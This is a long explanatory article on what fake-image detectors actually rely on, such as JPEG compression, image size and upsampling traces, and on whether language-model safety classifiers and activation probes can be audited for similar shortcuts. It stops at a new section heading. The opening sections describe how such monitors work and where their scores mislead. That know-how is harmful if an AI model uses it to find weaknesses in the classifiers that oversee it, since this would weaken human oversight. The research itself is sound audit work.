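# What Fake-Image Detectors Rely On, and Whether Safety Classifiers Can Be Audited the Same Way

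## Detectors, safety classifiers and shortcuts

A detector of AI-generated images scores an image, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is that an image generator made it. A safety classifier scores a piece of text, or the internal state of a language model while it handles that text, for signs of harm, manipulation or deception. Language models are the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers build both detectors and safety classifiers by collecting labelled examples and training a neural network until its scores agree with the labels. Nobody writes down what makes an image fake or a request harmful, so a good test score doesn't show which property of the examples the network is using. Image detectors have often turned out to rely on the file format, compression history or size of the image. Researchers have since begun to examine safety classifiers for the same fault.

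### Training on labelled examples

Developers train a detector on photographs, labelled 0, and generated images, labelled 1. The network gives each image a score, and after every batch the training procedure adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have brought the scores closer to the labels. Developers hold out part of the collection, usually chosen at random, and test the detector on it. The detector classifies an image as generated if its score is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

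This simple method can work surprisingly well. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and Owens (2019) trained a standard image classifier on the output of a single generator, ProGAN, and it recognised images from many other generators of the time. But in a comparison that Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, the same detector averages 76.0% accuracy on ForenSynths, a benchmark from its own period, and 53.3% on the later GenImage, where guessing would get about half right.

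What a fake-image detector learns depends heavily on where its real and fake training images come from. According to *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), researchers at first trained classifiers directly on real and fake images from different sources, so the two sets also differed in content, size and format in ways unrelated to generation.

Safety classifiers come in two main forms. A text guard is a language model that reads the conversation and labels it. A probe is a much smaller classifier that works on activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes for each token (a word or word fragment) as it processes a text. For example, the probe in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) is a small network that takes the 4,096 activations the model Llama 3.1 8B produces at its final layer for the last token of a prompt, and learns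 to map them to 1 for harmful and 0 for benign.

Text classifiers and probes can be trained on the same data. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained both on a set of roughly 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. Claude models wrote all of the prompts, including the harmless ones. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used over a million chunks of agent conversations, which a language model had labelled.

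Probes are appealing because they use activations the monitored model has already computed, so they need little extra compute. Anthropic uses a probe to screen all of Claude's traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Google DeepMind has also deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini, drawing on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), who found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. This at least hints that the probes' scores depended partly on something other than harmfulness.

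### What the scores measure

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when one class is rare, as harmful requests are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 93 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. Its accuracy is just under 95%, lower than the 99% of a classifier that never flags anything.

Recall, the share of truly harmful (or truly generated) items that the classifier flags, shows the difference, at 93% against zero. Recall is not enough on its own, though, because flagging everything gives a recall of 100%. It should be read alongside another measure, such as the false positive rate or precision. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged, which is 5% in the example. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The example's classifier raises 93 correct flags and 495 false ones, so its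 precision is only about 16%.

All of these figures depend on the threshold, so developers of safety classifiers usually fix the false positive rate and then report recall. Alfano and colleagues report that their probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks with a threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses a stricter setting, 1% of 10,000 ordinary benign prompts, for both text guards and probes.

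PR-AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall at all thresholds. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give roughly the share of positives in the data, 0.01 in the example above. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so random scores give 0.5 however rare the positives are. By that measure, the best tuned detector in *REALIS* (2026) reaches 0.752 on the processed images from open-source generators in its hardest test set, so detection is still far from solved on difficult material.

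Many researchers prefer to evaluate a detector by its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real images and its accuracy on fake ones. This prevents a detector from scoring well merely by favouring whichever class has more images.

### What a shortcut is

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions such as real use. They classify decision rules by the kinds of data on which they work. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails on data gathered differently. The intended solution works on all three.

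In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes switched corners, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller. Tests on pictures with the same layout can't show which of these rules a network has learned, so the researchers recommend out-of-distribution tests, which use data that differ systematically from the training set.

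Real classifiers have relied on shortcuts. Some recognised cows by the grass under them and failed on cows at the beach. One system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Models also learn shortcuts from text. The language model BERT scored above chance on a test of argument comprehension by responding to the word "not".

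*Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that every real image in the Chameleon benchmark is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only 1 of its 11,170 generated images is. A detector that labels images real only if they are 500 pixels wide would therefore make one mistake on the benchmark, but it would be useless elsewhere.

Geirhos and colleagues caution that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". This matters for detectors because calling a cue a shortcut assumes a view about where the classifier will be used and which cues it should rely on.

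### Generation traces, processing traces and visible flaws

Three kinds of cue can reveal, or seem to reveal, that an image is generated. One kind is visible flaws, which are errors a person can point to. *Chroma Clues* (2026) lists typical ones from early generators, such as a wrong number of fingers, eyes of different colours and smudged structures. *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts such flaws into three levels: low-level distortions like warped edges, badly built objects, and scenes that break common sense or physical law.

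Generation traces are statistical marks, mostly too faint to see, that the generator leaves in the pixels. Processing traces come from storing, compressing or resizing a file, and appear in both real photographs and fakes. Understanding how a detector can confuse the two requires the concept of a frequency spectrum.

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions. Broad stripes (low frequencies) carry slow changes such as the gradient of a sky, and narrow stripes (high frequencies) carry fine detail such as hair, fabric and sensor grain. The spectrum records how strong each pattern is, and people usually draw it as a square with the broadest waves at the centre and the finest at the edge. In most photographs, the strength falls fairly smoothly from the centre outwards. A faint texture that repeats every few pixels may be invisible in the image but shows up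 in the spectrum as isolated bright dots. Image generators can produce such textures during upsampling, when they enlarge a small internal grid to full size.

JPEG compression also leaves a regular pattern. The encoder cuts the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and applies a cosine transform to each, which turns the block's 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern within the block, from a flat average to a fine checkerboard. Almost nothing is lost up to this point. The encoder then divides each coefficient by a step size and stores the result rounded to a whole number, which the decoder multiplies by the step size again. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 3.7, is rounded to 4, and comes back as 40. A coefficient of 4 becomes 0.4 and is rounded to 0, so its wave pattern is lost. Lower quality settings use larger steps, and the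 steps are generally largest for the fine patterns, which people notice least.

After decompression, the coefficients therefore cluster at multiples of the step size, and slight seams can appear every eight pixels. Converting the file to PNG, which stores pixels exactly, preserves these marks. *Beyond Semantic Features* (2025) points out that many public datasets pair generated images in PNG with photographs that carry JPEG traces, and that some detectors have come to depend on this difference. Most such processing cues are in the high frequencies, as are many generation traces, so a network that has learned to respond to fine regular texture could be responding to either.

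### Which cues count as legitimate

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, a framework for measuring how image processing skews detectors, hold that a detector should concentrate on imperceptible low-level traces. They reason that generated images often look exactly like photographs, so the content is of little help. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) takes the same position and bases a training method on it. The method produces each fake from a real image, so that the two share a subject and the detector is left to learn the generator's marks. On this view, a detector should rely on the dots that upsampling leaves in an image's spectrum, while a compression trace is a shortcut, even though a person can see neither.

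Other researchers want evidence that a person can check. Xiao and colleagues consider a bare yes-or-no answer based on low-level signals unconvincing in practice. In *Defake-o3*, Deng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a detector that zooms into suspicious regions and returns boxes, each with a description of what is wrong inside it. For its training data, three annotators checked whether each proposed flaw's description matched the contents of its box and whether the flaw was specific to AI generation. "Smooth skin" fails the second test because retouched photographs have it too.

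The use of detectors in court gives a practical reason for this position. Kennedys' *86% fake*, a law firm's commentary, warns that a proprietary detector that gives a confidence score but no audit trail may be challenged under Rule 702, the US federal rule on expert testimony. The forensic scientist Hany Farid works from geometry, shadows and reflections (Longreads, 2026, summarising a profile in *Science*), which an expert can explain step by step.

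Visible flaws become rarer as generators improve, and a detector that looks for flaws has no evidence to show when an image has none. Deng and colleagues allow for this by letting their system call an image fake without drawing any boxes and offer only a general impression. A detector's written explanations can also be unreliable, even when they are fluent. *EviDet* (2026) notes that they may cite flaws that are absent from the image, or real flaws that played no part in the decision.

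Low-level traces are easy to damage. In *Déjà VAE*, the trained detectors lost 19 to 27 points after either one resize followed by a JPEG save or a mild blur, while a detector that works from image content lost at most 8. A trace specific to one generator also doesn't help detect images from generators that don't leave it. Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, such a trace is a shortcut when the goal is to detect AI images in general, even though the generator really produced it.

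The two camps are partly arguing about different things, namely whether a cue holds up where the detector will be used and whether someone else can verify it. How much verification matters depends on how the result is used. Jia and colleagues observe that a score may be good enough to decide which images a human should review and still be "far too weak for a public accusation". Neither camp defends relying on compression history or image size. Deng and colleagues standardised file formats and matched aspect ratios in their training data for much the same reason that Ricker and colleagues test for processing effects.

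### Ways to find out what a classifier uses

An attribution map is a heatmap that gives each pixel or word a share of the classifier's score. One common method measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Each map covers only one input, so shortcuts that the classifier uses occasionally are easy to miss. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) cites the photo collection PASCAL VOC, where about 20% of the training pictures of horses carried a watermark that a classifier could use instead of the horse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that different attribution methods can produce substantially different maps for the same prediction. Maps are also harder to use with fake-image detectors, because they show which parts of an image affected the score, while compression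 traces are spread across the whole image.

Matched-pair tests change one property of an input, keep its true label and compare the scores. A photograph saved as a JPEG is still a photograph, so any change in its score comes from the compression. Ricker and colleagues call the difference the score shift, C(T(x)) − C(x), where x is the image, T the change and C the detector's score. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 is a shift of −0.5, towards "real". If compression only removes useful traces, the scores of real and generated images move towards the middle from opposite sides, whereas if both move in the same direction, the detector has associated compression with one of the labels. These tests only cover changes that someone thinks to try.

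Ablation means removing a patch of an image, a phrase in a prompt or a unit inside the network, and checking whether the output changes. To remove a unit, the experimenter sets it to zero or to its average value. Unlike a heatmap, ablation gives direct evidence that the output depends on what was removed. It can still mislead, because covering a patch with a grey square makes an image unlike the training images, and other units sometimes compensate for a missing one.

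Probes are used for research as well as for safety classification. For example, a researcher could train a probe on a detector's activations to predict whether an image had ever been a JPEG. Success would show that the detector contains this information, but not that it uses it. For this reason, Barez and colleagues treat ordinary probing as correlational until someone intervenes on what the probe found.

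A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require such a guess. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few active features from a very long list, sometimes millions of entries, while losing as little information as possible. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it, often with a language model's help. In a classifier meant to respond to harm, a feature that seems to represent "text copied from a template" would clearly be worth investigating. The name is still a hypothesis, however, and Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may be illusory or have no causal role in the model's behavior.

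## Frequency patterns left by image generators

Most image generators upsample a small internal grid, often in several steps, which can leave bright dots in the image's frequency spectrum. The first realistic generators were mostly generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by competing with a second network that tries to recognise their output. In 2019 and 2020, several research groups showed that even simple classifiers could spot GAN images from their frequency spectra, and frequency patterns became a common explanation of what detectors respond to. Later experiments support that explanation for some detectors and contradict it for others.

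### Why upsampling marks an image

A generator can double the length of a row of pixels by inserting a zero after every pixel and then applying a smoothing filter, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours and so fills the gaps. In transposed convolution, the network learns the filter's weights during training, while in nearest-neighbour interpolation the weights are fixed and the filter copies each pixel into the gap beside it. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, proved that inserting the zeros repeats the row's spectrum.

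The proof needs only the definition of the discrete Fourier transform, which computes the spectrum. For a row of N samples x(0), …, x(N−1), it is

X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N−1.

The size of the complex number X(k) gives the strength of the wave that completes k cycles along the row. For the row [1, 2, 3, 4], the weights at k = 1 are 1, −i, −1 and i, so X(1) = 1 − 2i − 3 + 4i = −2+2i. The whole transform is 10, −2+2i, −2, −2−2i. The first value, 10, is the sum of the samples and represents overall brightness.

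Zero insertion turns the row [1, 2, 3, 4] into [1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, 0]. The zeros add nothing to the transform's sum. Each original sample moves from position n to position 2n in a row of eight, so its weight is e^(−2πik·2n/8), which equals its old weight, e^(−2πikn/4). These weights repeat every time k rises by 4, and k now runs from 0 to 7, so the new transform contains the old one twice: 10, −2+2i, −2, −2−2i, 10, −2+2i, −2, −2−2i.

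The second 10 is at k = 4, the fastest possible wave in a row of eight samples, which alternates between high and low at every sample. It appears there because inserting zeros makes even a flat row alternate strongly. For example, [5, 5, 5, 5] becomes [5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0]. In two dimensions, the same process produces a checkerboard.

The smoothing filter is supposed to remove the copies. Nearest-neighbour interpolation gives [1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4], which reduces the value at k = 4 to zero. But values of size 2.2 remain at k = 3 and k = 5, where a perfect filter would leave nothing. These are not small compared with the genuine wave at k = 1, which has size 5.2. A learned filter may do worse, and any filter that smooths too heavily blurs the picture.

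When a generator doubles an image's resolution twice, the first doubling puts a copy of the brightness value halfway along the spectrum. The second moves that copy to the quarter mark and adds new ones at one half and three quarters. Zhang and colleagues saw bright blobs at one quarter and three quarters of the width in the spectrum of a fake face whose generator had two upsampling steps.

A generator's later layers could in principle correct these patterns. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (Durall, Keuper and Keuper, 2020) tested this by shrinking real images to half size and training a small network to restore them. Transposed convolution added too much high-frequency energy, and interpolation left too little. A single layer of 3×3 filters could not correct the spectrum, even when the training objective heavily penalised spectral errors, but three layers of 5×5 filters largely could.

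### Detectors that recognised GAN images

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on CycleGAN, which turns pictures of one kind of thing into another, such as zebras into horses. They trained one classifier on the pixels of real and fake horse pictures and another on the spectra of the same pictures, then tested both on 14 categories. The pixel classifier averaged 81.2% accuracy and the spectrum classifier 92.9%. They also built a simulator that passes real photographs through GAN-style upsampling and reproduces them almost unchanged. A spectrum classifier trained only on horse photographs and these reproductions averaged 94.0% on CycleGAN images, although its training data included none. Classifiers trained on apple pictures did worse, at 57.1% for spectra and 63.7% for pixels, which the researchers attributed to heavy compression of the original apple pictures.

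Durall and colleagues reduced each image to a curve showing the strength of its spectrum at each frequency, summed over all directions. A basic classifier using this curve reached up to 100% accuracy on public collections of faces. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019) looked only at the high-frequency end of such curves, where the strength kept falling in real photographs but stayed roughly constant in generated images.

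*Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) trained a linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, on whole-image cosine transforms of 16,000 real faces and 16,000 faces generated by StyleGAN. The classifier scored 100% on the 10,000 test images, compared with 75.78% when it used raw pixels.

They then trained three StyleGANs on bedroom pictures, changing only the upsampling method. Accuracy on the transformed images was 98.24% for nearest-neighbour upsampling, 85.96% for bilinear, which smooths more, and 84.20% for a filter that smooths even more. This drop in accuracy is good evidence that upsampling causes at least part of the pattern.

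Wang and colleagues gave their detector ordinary pixels. They used 20 ProGAN generators, each specialised in one category such as cats or buses, and assembled 720,000 training images, half of them generated and half real. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on this collection. In one version they blurred a random 10% of the training images and JPEG-compressed a random 10%. These are its results on other GANs, with equal numbers of real and fake images in each test:

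| Generator | PR-AUC | Accuracy at the original threshold |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 0.996 | 87.1% |
| StarGAN | 0.982 | 91.7% |
| CycleGAN | 0.935 | 85.2% |
| GauGAN | 0.895 | 78.9% |
| BigGAN | 0.845 | 70.2% |

The detector usually ranked fakes above real images, but the threshold it had learned on ProGAN worked poorly for some generators. Its accuracy was close to chance on face swaps (53.5%) and on photographs upscaled by a network (50.5%). Blurring and compressing the training images improved detection for most generators, even though the test images were neither blurred nor compressed. On BigGAN, PR-AUC rose from 0.722 without either operation to 0.882 when the researchers applied each one to half the training images.

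### Whether the flaw is built in

Durall and colleagues described the spectral errors as independent of the generator's architecture. Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) disagreed in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*. They reasoned that only the last upsampling step can directly cause errors at the highest frequencies, because the earlier layers produce grids too coarse to contain those frequencies.

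Researchers trained three GANs on 128×128 celebrity faces with 13 versions of the last upsampling step, making 39 runs. Every run that used zero insertion in that step showed excess energy at high frequencies. Of the 24 runs that used nearest-neighbour or bilinear interpolation instead, 22 avoided the excess, with comparable image quality. The researchers then rebuilt the detector from *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, which uses three numbers describing how the spectrum falls off, and trained it on images from the unmodified GANs. It caught 68% to nearly 100% of the images from the other zero-insertion versions, but at most 0.5% of those from the interpolated versions.

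The change doesn't always work. In StarGAN at 256×256, nearest-neighbour interpolation left the discrepancy in place and the detector still caught 52% of the fakes, while with bilinear interpolation it caught none. Chandrasegaran and colleagues set out only to provide counterexamples, so a few were enough. They also noticed that the code Durall and colleagues had released combined the spectral penalty with nearest-neighbour interpolation and larger filters in the last step. The interpolation and larger filters together mostly closed the discrepancy without the penalty.

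Their objection applies to the high end of the ring-averaged curve. It doesn't rule out the grid patterns, because a few isolated peaks barely change an average taken around a whole ring. StyleGAN uses bilinear upsampling by default, and Frank and colleagues could still separate its images from real ones. But a detector based on the fall-off alone relies on a design choice that a developer can reverse by changing one layer.

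### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Some work directly on pixels, while latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed grid that a decoder then enlarges to a full image. The decoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress images and restore them.

In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023), Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues compared GANs with latent and pixel-based diffusion models. For 1,000 images from each source, they subtracted a denoised copy to remove most of the content, then averaged the spectra of what was left. Two latent diffusion models that enlarge their latent grid fourfold had peaks at multiples of 1/4, and one that enlarges it eightfold had peaks at multiples of 1/8. These are the frequencies at which enlargement should repeat the spectrum. Diffusion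 models that work directly on pixels can lack these regular peaks. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022) found them in images from a latent diffusion model but not in those from ADM or PNDM. The latent diffusion model's peaks were weaker than those of GANs.

Besides the peaks, generated images also differed from real ones in how their energy was spread across frequencies. Corvi and colleagues compared each generator's images with the photographs used to train it, so that a difference in subject matter couldn't explain the result. The photographs' spectra closely followed the smooth decline expected of natural images. The generated images' spectra departed from it at middle and high frequencies, usually by having too little energy in the middle range, and the generators reproduced diagonal detail especially poorly.

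More recent work attributes much of the trace left by latent diffusion to the decoder. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) studied inpainting, in which a generator replaces one region of a photograph. The decoder redraws the whole picture, so the spectrum changes even in the unedited background. Passing a photograph through Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder, without generating anything, reproduced 97.3% of that background change. The diffusion step added only 1.6%. A detector that relies on this trace could therefore flag a real photograph that has only been through the autoencoder.

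The trace can also be specific to one decoder. *Déjà VAE* tests whether a second pass through an autoencoder changes an image less than it would change a photograph. With the generator's exact decoder, the method caught 94–100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion at a 5% false positive rate. With near-identical decoders, it caught 7–42%. Jia and colleagues point out more generally that early detectors could recognise one production pipeline more reliably than they could tell whether an image was synthetic.

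Upsampling may not explain every frequency pattern either. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports a rise at the highest frequencies of generated images. The rise disappeared when the researchers removed the network's nonlinear activations, the simple functions between layers that let a network compute more than weighted sums. It became much weaker when they replaced the trained weights with random ones. Neither result would be expected if zero insertion alone caused the rise.

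### JPEG and JPEG AI

Ordinary JPEG compression weakens these traces by discarding fine detail. It can also mask them, because its eight-pixel block pattern produces frequency peaks at multiples of 1/8, as eightfold upsampling does. Corvi and colleagues found that strong JPEG compression completely hid the original regular texture in Stable Diffusion images.

Image generators can also learn the eight-pixel grid that JPEG compression leaves in photographs. Two diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs, all saved as JPEGs at quality 75, produced images with this grid. Two others trained on ImageNet, where the grid was barely visible, did not. Because the grid can appear in both real and generated images, a detector that treats it as a sign of either could misclassify them.

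Compression can severely reduce accuracy. Frank and colleagues trained a small network to identify which of five sources a bedroom image came from, and its accuracy fell from 99.64% to 71.86% when they compressed about half the test images. Training on compressed images brought it back up to 94.83%. Later frequency-based detectors, such as SPAI and AIDE, are also sensitive to compression. Some patterns survive JPEG compression, however. The rise at the highest frequencies that *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning* describes was still visible at quality 60.

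JPEG AI, an international standard since February 2025, can leave patterns in real photographs that resemble those in generated images. It uses a neural network to compress a photograph into a small grid of numbers, which a decoder enlarges when someone opens the file. Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, found peaks in the spectra of these photographs that were similar to those of generated images but fainter. They ran nine detector variants on the same images before and after JPEG AI compression, mostly on datasets that each detector's developers had used.

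The table shows the share of real photographs that five of the variants misclassified as fake. Bits per pixel (bpp) is the file size in bits divided by the number of pixels. A 12-megapixel photograph takes up about 180 kilobytes at 0.12 bpp and 1.5 megabytes at 1.0 bpp.

| Detector | Before | 0.12 bpp | 0.25 bpp | 0.5 bpp | 1.0 bpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 10% blur and JPEG in training | 4% | 56% | 35% | 16% | 6% |
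| Wang and colleagues, 50% blur and JPEG in training | 1% | 16% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 that keeps fine detail in its first layer | 3% | 96% | 86% | 38% | 8% |
| Classifier on features from CLIP, a general image-and-text model | 2% | 42% | 19% | 8% | 4% |
| NPR, which reads relations between neighbouring pixels | 13% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

JPEG AI compression can make detectors mistake real photographs for fakes. This often happens at strong compression, and for some detectors it happens at every setting in the table. The photographs still scored well on standard measures of visual quality, so gross visible damage is an unlikely cause. NPR, which was designed to detect the structure that upsampling leaves among neighbouring pixels, did worst. The ResNet-50 with the finer first layer was also affected more than either of Wang and colleagues' versions.

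Ordinary JPEG compression made most of the same detectors miss more fakes. At quality 65, the share of generated images missed rose from 2% to 100% for NPR and from 54% to 85% for the finer ResNet-50. But one detector, trained on latent diffusion images, missed fewer fakes after compression, and the share of real photographs it labeled fake rose from 0% to 11%. The generator may have copied JPEG patterns into that detector's training fakes, which would explain why the detector treated compression as a sign of generation.

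Cannas and colleagues retrained another detector with JPEG AI versions of 20% of its training images. This cut its false positive rate from 96% to 65% at 0.12 bits per pixel, and from 32% to 16% at 1.0 bits per pixel, so training on the format helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) proposes a statistical cue for telling JPEG AI photographs from generated images.

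### Whether a given detector uses the pattern

A detector could use any peaks in the average spectrum of a generator's images, but a network trained on pixels may have learned an easier cue. For example, Wang and colleagues found dots or lines in the average spectra of most generators they examined, but relatively few in ProGAN's, and ProGAN supplied all the fakes in their detector's training set. The detector also still separated real images from ProGAN fakes perfectly after blurring, and they concluded that the useful artifacts may exist across frequency bands. Later work found that colour was one of the detector's cues.

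Zhang and colleagues gave their classifier only the spectrum of each image, so it had to use the strengths of frequencies. Subject matter and compression also change those strengths, so this alone does not show that the classifier relied on traces left by the generator. Their simulator provides better evidence because each simulated fake had the same content as its real counterpart, which left the classifier little to learn except what the rebuilding had changed.

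Attribution in the frequency domain measures how much the classifier itself relies on each frequency. This is straightforward in a linear classifier, because each weight belongs to one frequency. Frank and colleagues trained one with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero and plotted the rest. For the StyleGAN with the heaviest smoothing, whose average spectrum showed few obvious artifacts, the remaining weights still formed a grid, which is direct evidence that the classifier used a grid pattern. Because the Fourier transform is reversible, a researcher can also calculate how strongly a deep network's score responds to a small change in each frequency. The result is an attribution map over frequencies instead of pixels.

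Changing an image's frequencies and rerunning the detector gives more convincing evidence of what the detector relies on. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested detectors built on large general-purpose vision models such as DINOv3. It combined the low frequencies of a real image with the high frequencies of a regenerated one, and the reverse. The verdict depended mostly on which image supplied the low frequencies. Swapping only the lowest band, from 0 to 0.05 on the frequency scale, could turn a "fake" verdict into "real". These detectors are therefore very unlikely to depend mainly on fine upsampling texture. But a band contains many things, including shading and broad areas of colour, so the swap shows roughly where the cue is but not what it is.

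*Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) removed only the spectral peaks from generated images and reran several detectors. Most did not fundamentally depend on the peaks. This is probably the most direct evidence against the usual explanation, because it tests the feature that the average spectra had made well known.

Removing the spectral peaks from a fake image also damages the image, and the detector may react to that damage. The experimenter should therefore apply the same filter to real photographs and, in a separate test, remove a similar amount of energy from parts of the fakes' spectrum without peaks. If the detector's score for fakes falls only when the peaks are removed, and its score for real photographs rises when the same peaks are added, the detector is using the peaks.

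## A benchmark whose real images were JPEGs and whose fakes were not

Making the same change to real and generated images can also show whether a detector relies on compression. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Fake or JPEG?* on detectors trained on GenImage, one of the largest benchmarks in the field. They found that these detectors had partly learned to tell JPEG files from other files.

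### Mismatched files

*GenImage* (2023) pairs about 1.3 million photographs with roughly as many generated images. The photographs come from ImageNet, which sorts them into 1,000 classes. Eight generators (seven diffusion models and one GAN) produced the fakes from the same class names, so both halves show broadly the same subjects. Researchers usually train a detector on one generator's images and test it on all eight.

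ImageNet's photographs are JPEGs, most of them saved at quality 96, and the fakes are PNGs, so a detector could label every image correctly from its file format alone. Image size also differs. The photographs come in many sizes, while the fakes come in only four: 128×128 from BigGAN, 256×256 from ADM, GLIDE and VQDM, 512×512 from Wukong and two versions of Stable Diffusion, and 1024×1024 from Midjourney.

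Grommelt and colleagues checked six datasets, including GenImage and the one by Wang and colleagues. In all six, the generated images were PNGs and the photographs were all or mostly JPEGs. In four, the photographs also varied in size, while the fakes had one or a few fixed sizes. The other two resized the photographs to 256×256 to match the fakes. Resizing only the real images can create another mismatch, and *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* describes a case in which it left resampling traces that detectors could learn. The paper also notes that by 2013 researchers had found a similar compression mismatch in a dataset of doctored photographs.

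A file's extension doesn't reliably show whether the image has been JPEG-compressed. Most photographs in Wang and colleagues' dataset were JPEGs resaved as PNGs. Ricker and colleagues left out one part of the Synthbuster benchmark because its supposed PNGs turned out to have been JPEGs.

### Why the test needed real photographs

Grommelt and colleagues first reproduced the benchmark's baseline, a set of ResNet-50 detectors each trained on one generator. These detectors were nearly perfect on their own generator's images and often poor on others. When the researchers compressed the generated test images, accuracy averaged over all pairs of training and test generators was only 53.9% at quality 95 (mild compression) and 50.6% at quality 80. Precision stayed close to 1 but recall fell sharply, so the detectors still rarely flagged real photographs as fake but missed most fakes.

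Compression may have destroyed the generation traces that the detectors relied on, or the detectors may have learned to classify compressed images as real. Either way, compressed fakes would pass as photographs, so testing the detectors on compressed fakes can't show which explanation is correct.

Compressing real photographs can distinguish between the two explanations. A photograph has no generation traces to lose, so the first explanation gives no reason for compression to make it look more real. Compression might even make it look less real by damaging the grain that a camera sensor leaves. The second explanation predicts that detectors will recognise more photographs as real after compression.

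This test requires photographs that aren't already JPEGs, which rules out ImageNet. Grommelt and colleagues used FFHQ, a collection of face photographs available as 1024×1024 PNGs, and the detector trained on Midjourney images. The table shows the share of photographs it correctly labelled real:

| File | Correctly labelled real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
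| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 99.99% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

Saving the photographs as JPEGs at quality 95 cut the share wrongly flagged as fake from 19.6% to 5.2%. Photographs have no generation traces to lose, so compression itself must have pushed their scores towards "real".

The result doesn't show which effect of compression the detector responded to. JPEG leaves a block pattern, but it also removes fine detail, and a detector that treated plentiful fine detail as a sign of generation could produce the same table. Either cue depends on how the photographs were stored. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, argue that some detectors do rely on fine detail. They passed photographs through an autoencoder, which restored high frequencies that JPEG had probably removed. SAFE, a detector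 that uses only a high-frequency band, flagged 93% of the reconstructions, but far fewer once the researchers deleted a small part of the highest frequencies.

*Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) ran only the first half of the test. It compressed only the generated images, because most of its photographs were already JPEGs, and found that most detectors then tended to label the fakes real. This result fits two explanations equally well: compression removed the evidence the detectors relied on, or the detectors had learned to associate JPEG compression with real images.

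Ricker and colleagues showed that mismatched training files are enough to cause the effect. They trained one kind of classifier three times on the same photographs and matching fakes, changing only the compression. These are the average score shifts under JPEG compression over all the quality settings they tried, where a negative shift is towards "real":

| Training files | Shift for real images | Shift for generated images |
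|---|---|---|
| Random compression applied to both classes | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only real images compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only generated images compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

With mismatched training files, both classes moved together, towards whichever label had gone with compression in training.

### The same fault in DIRE

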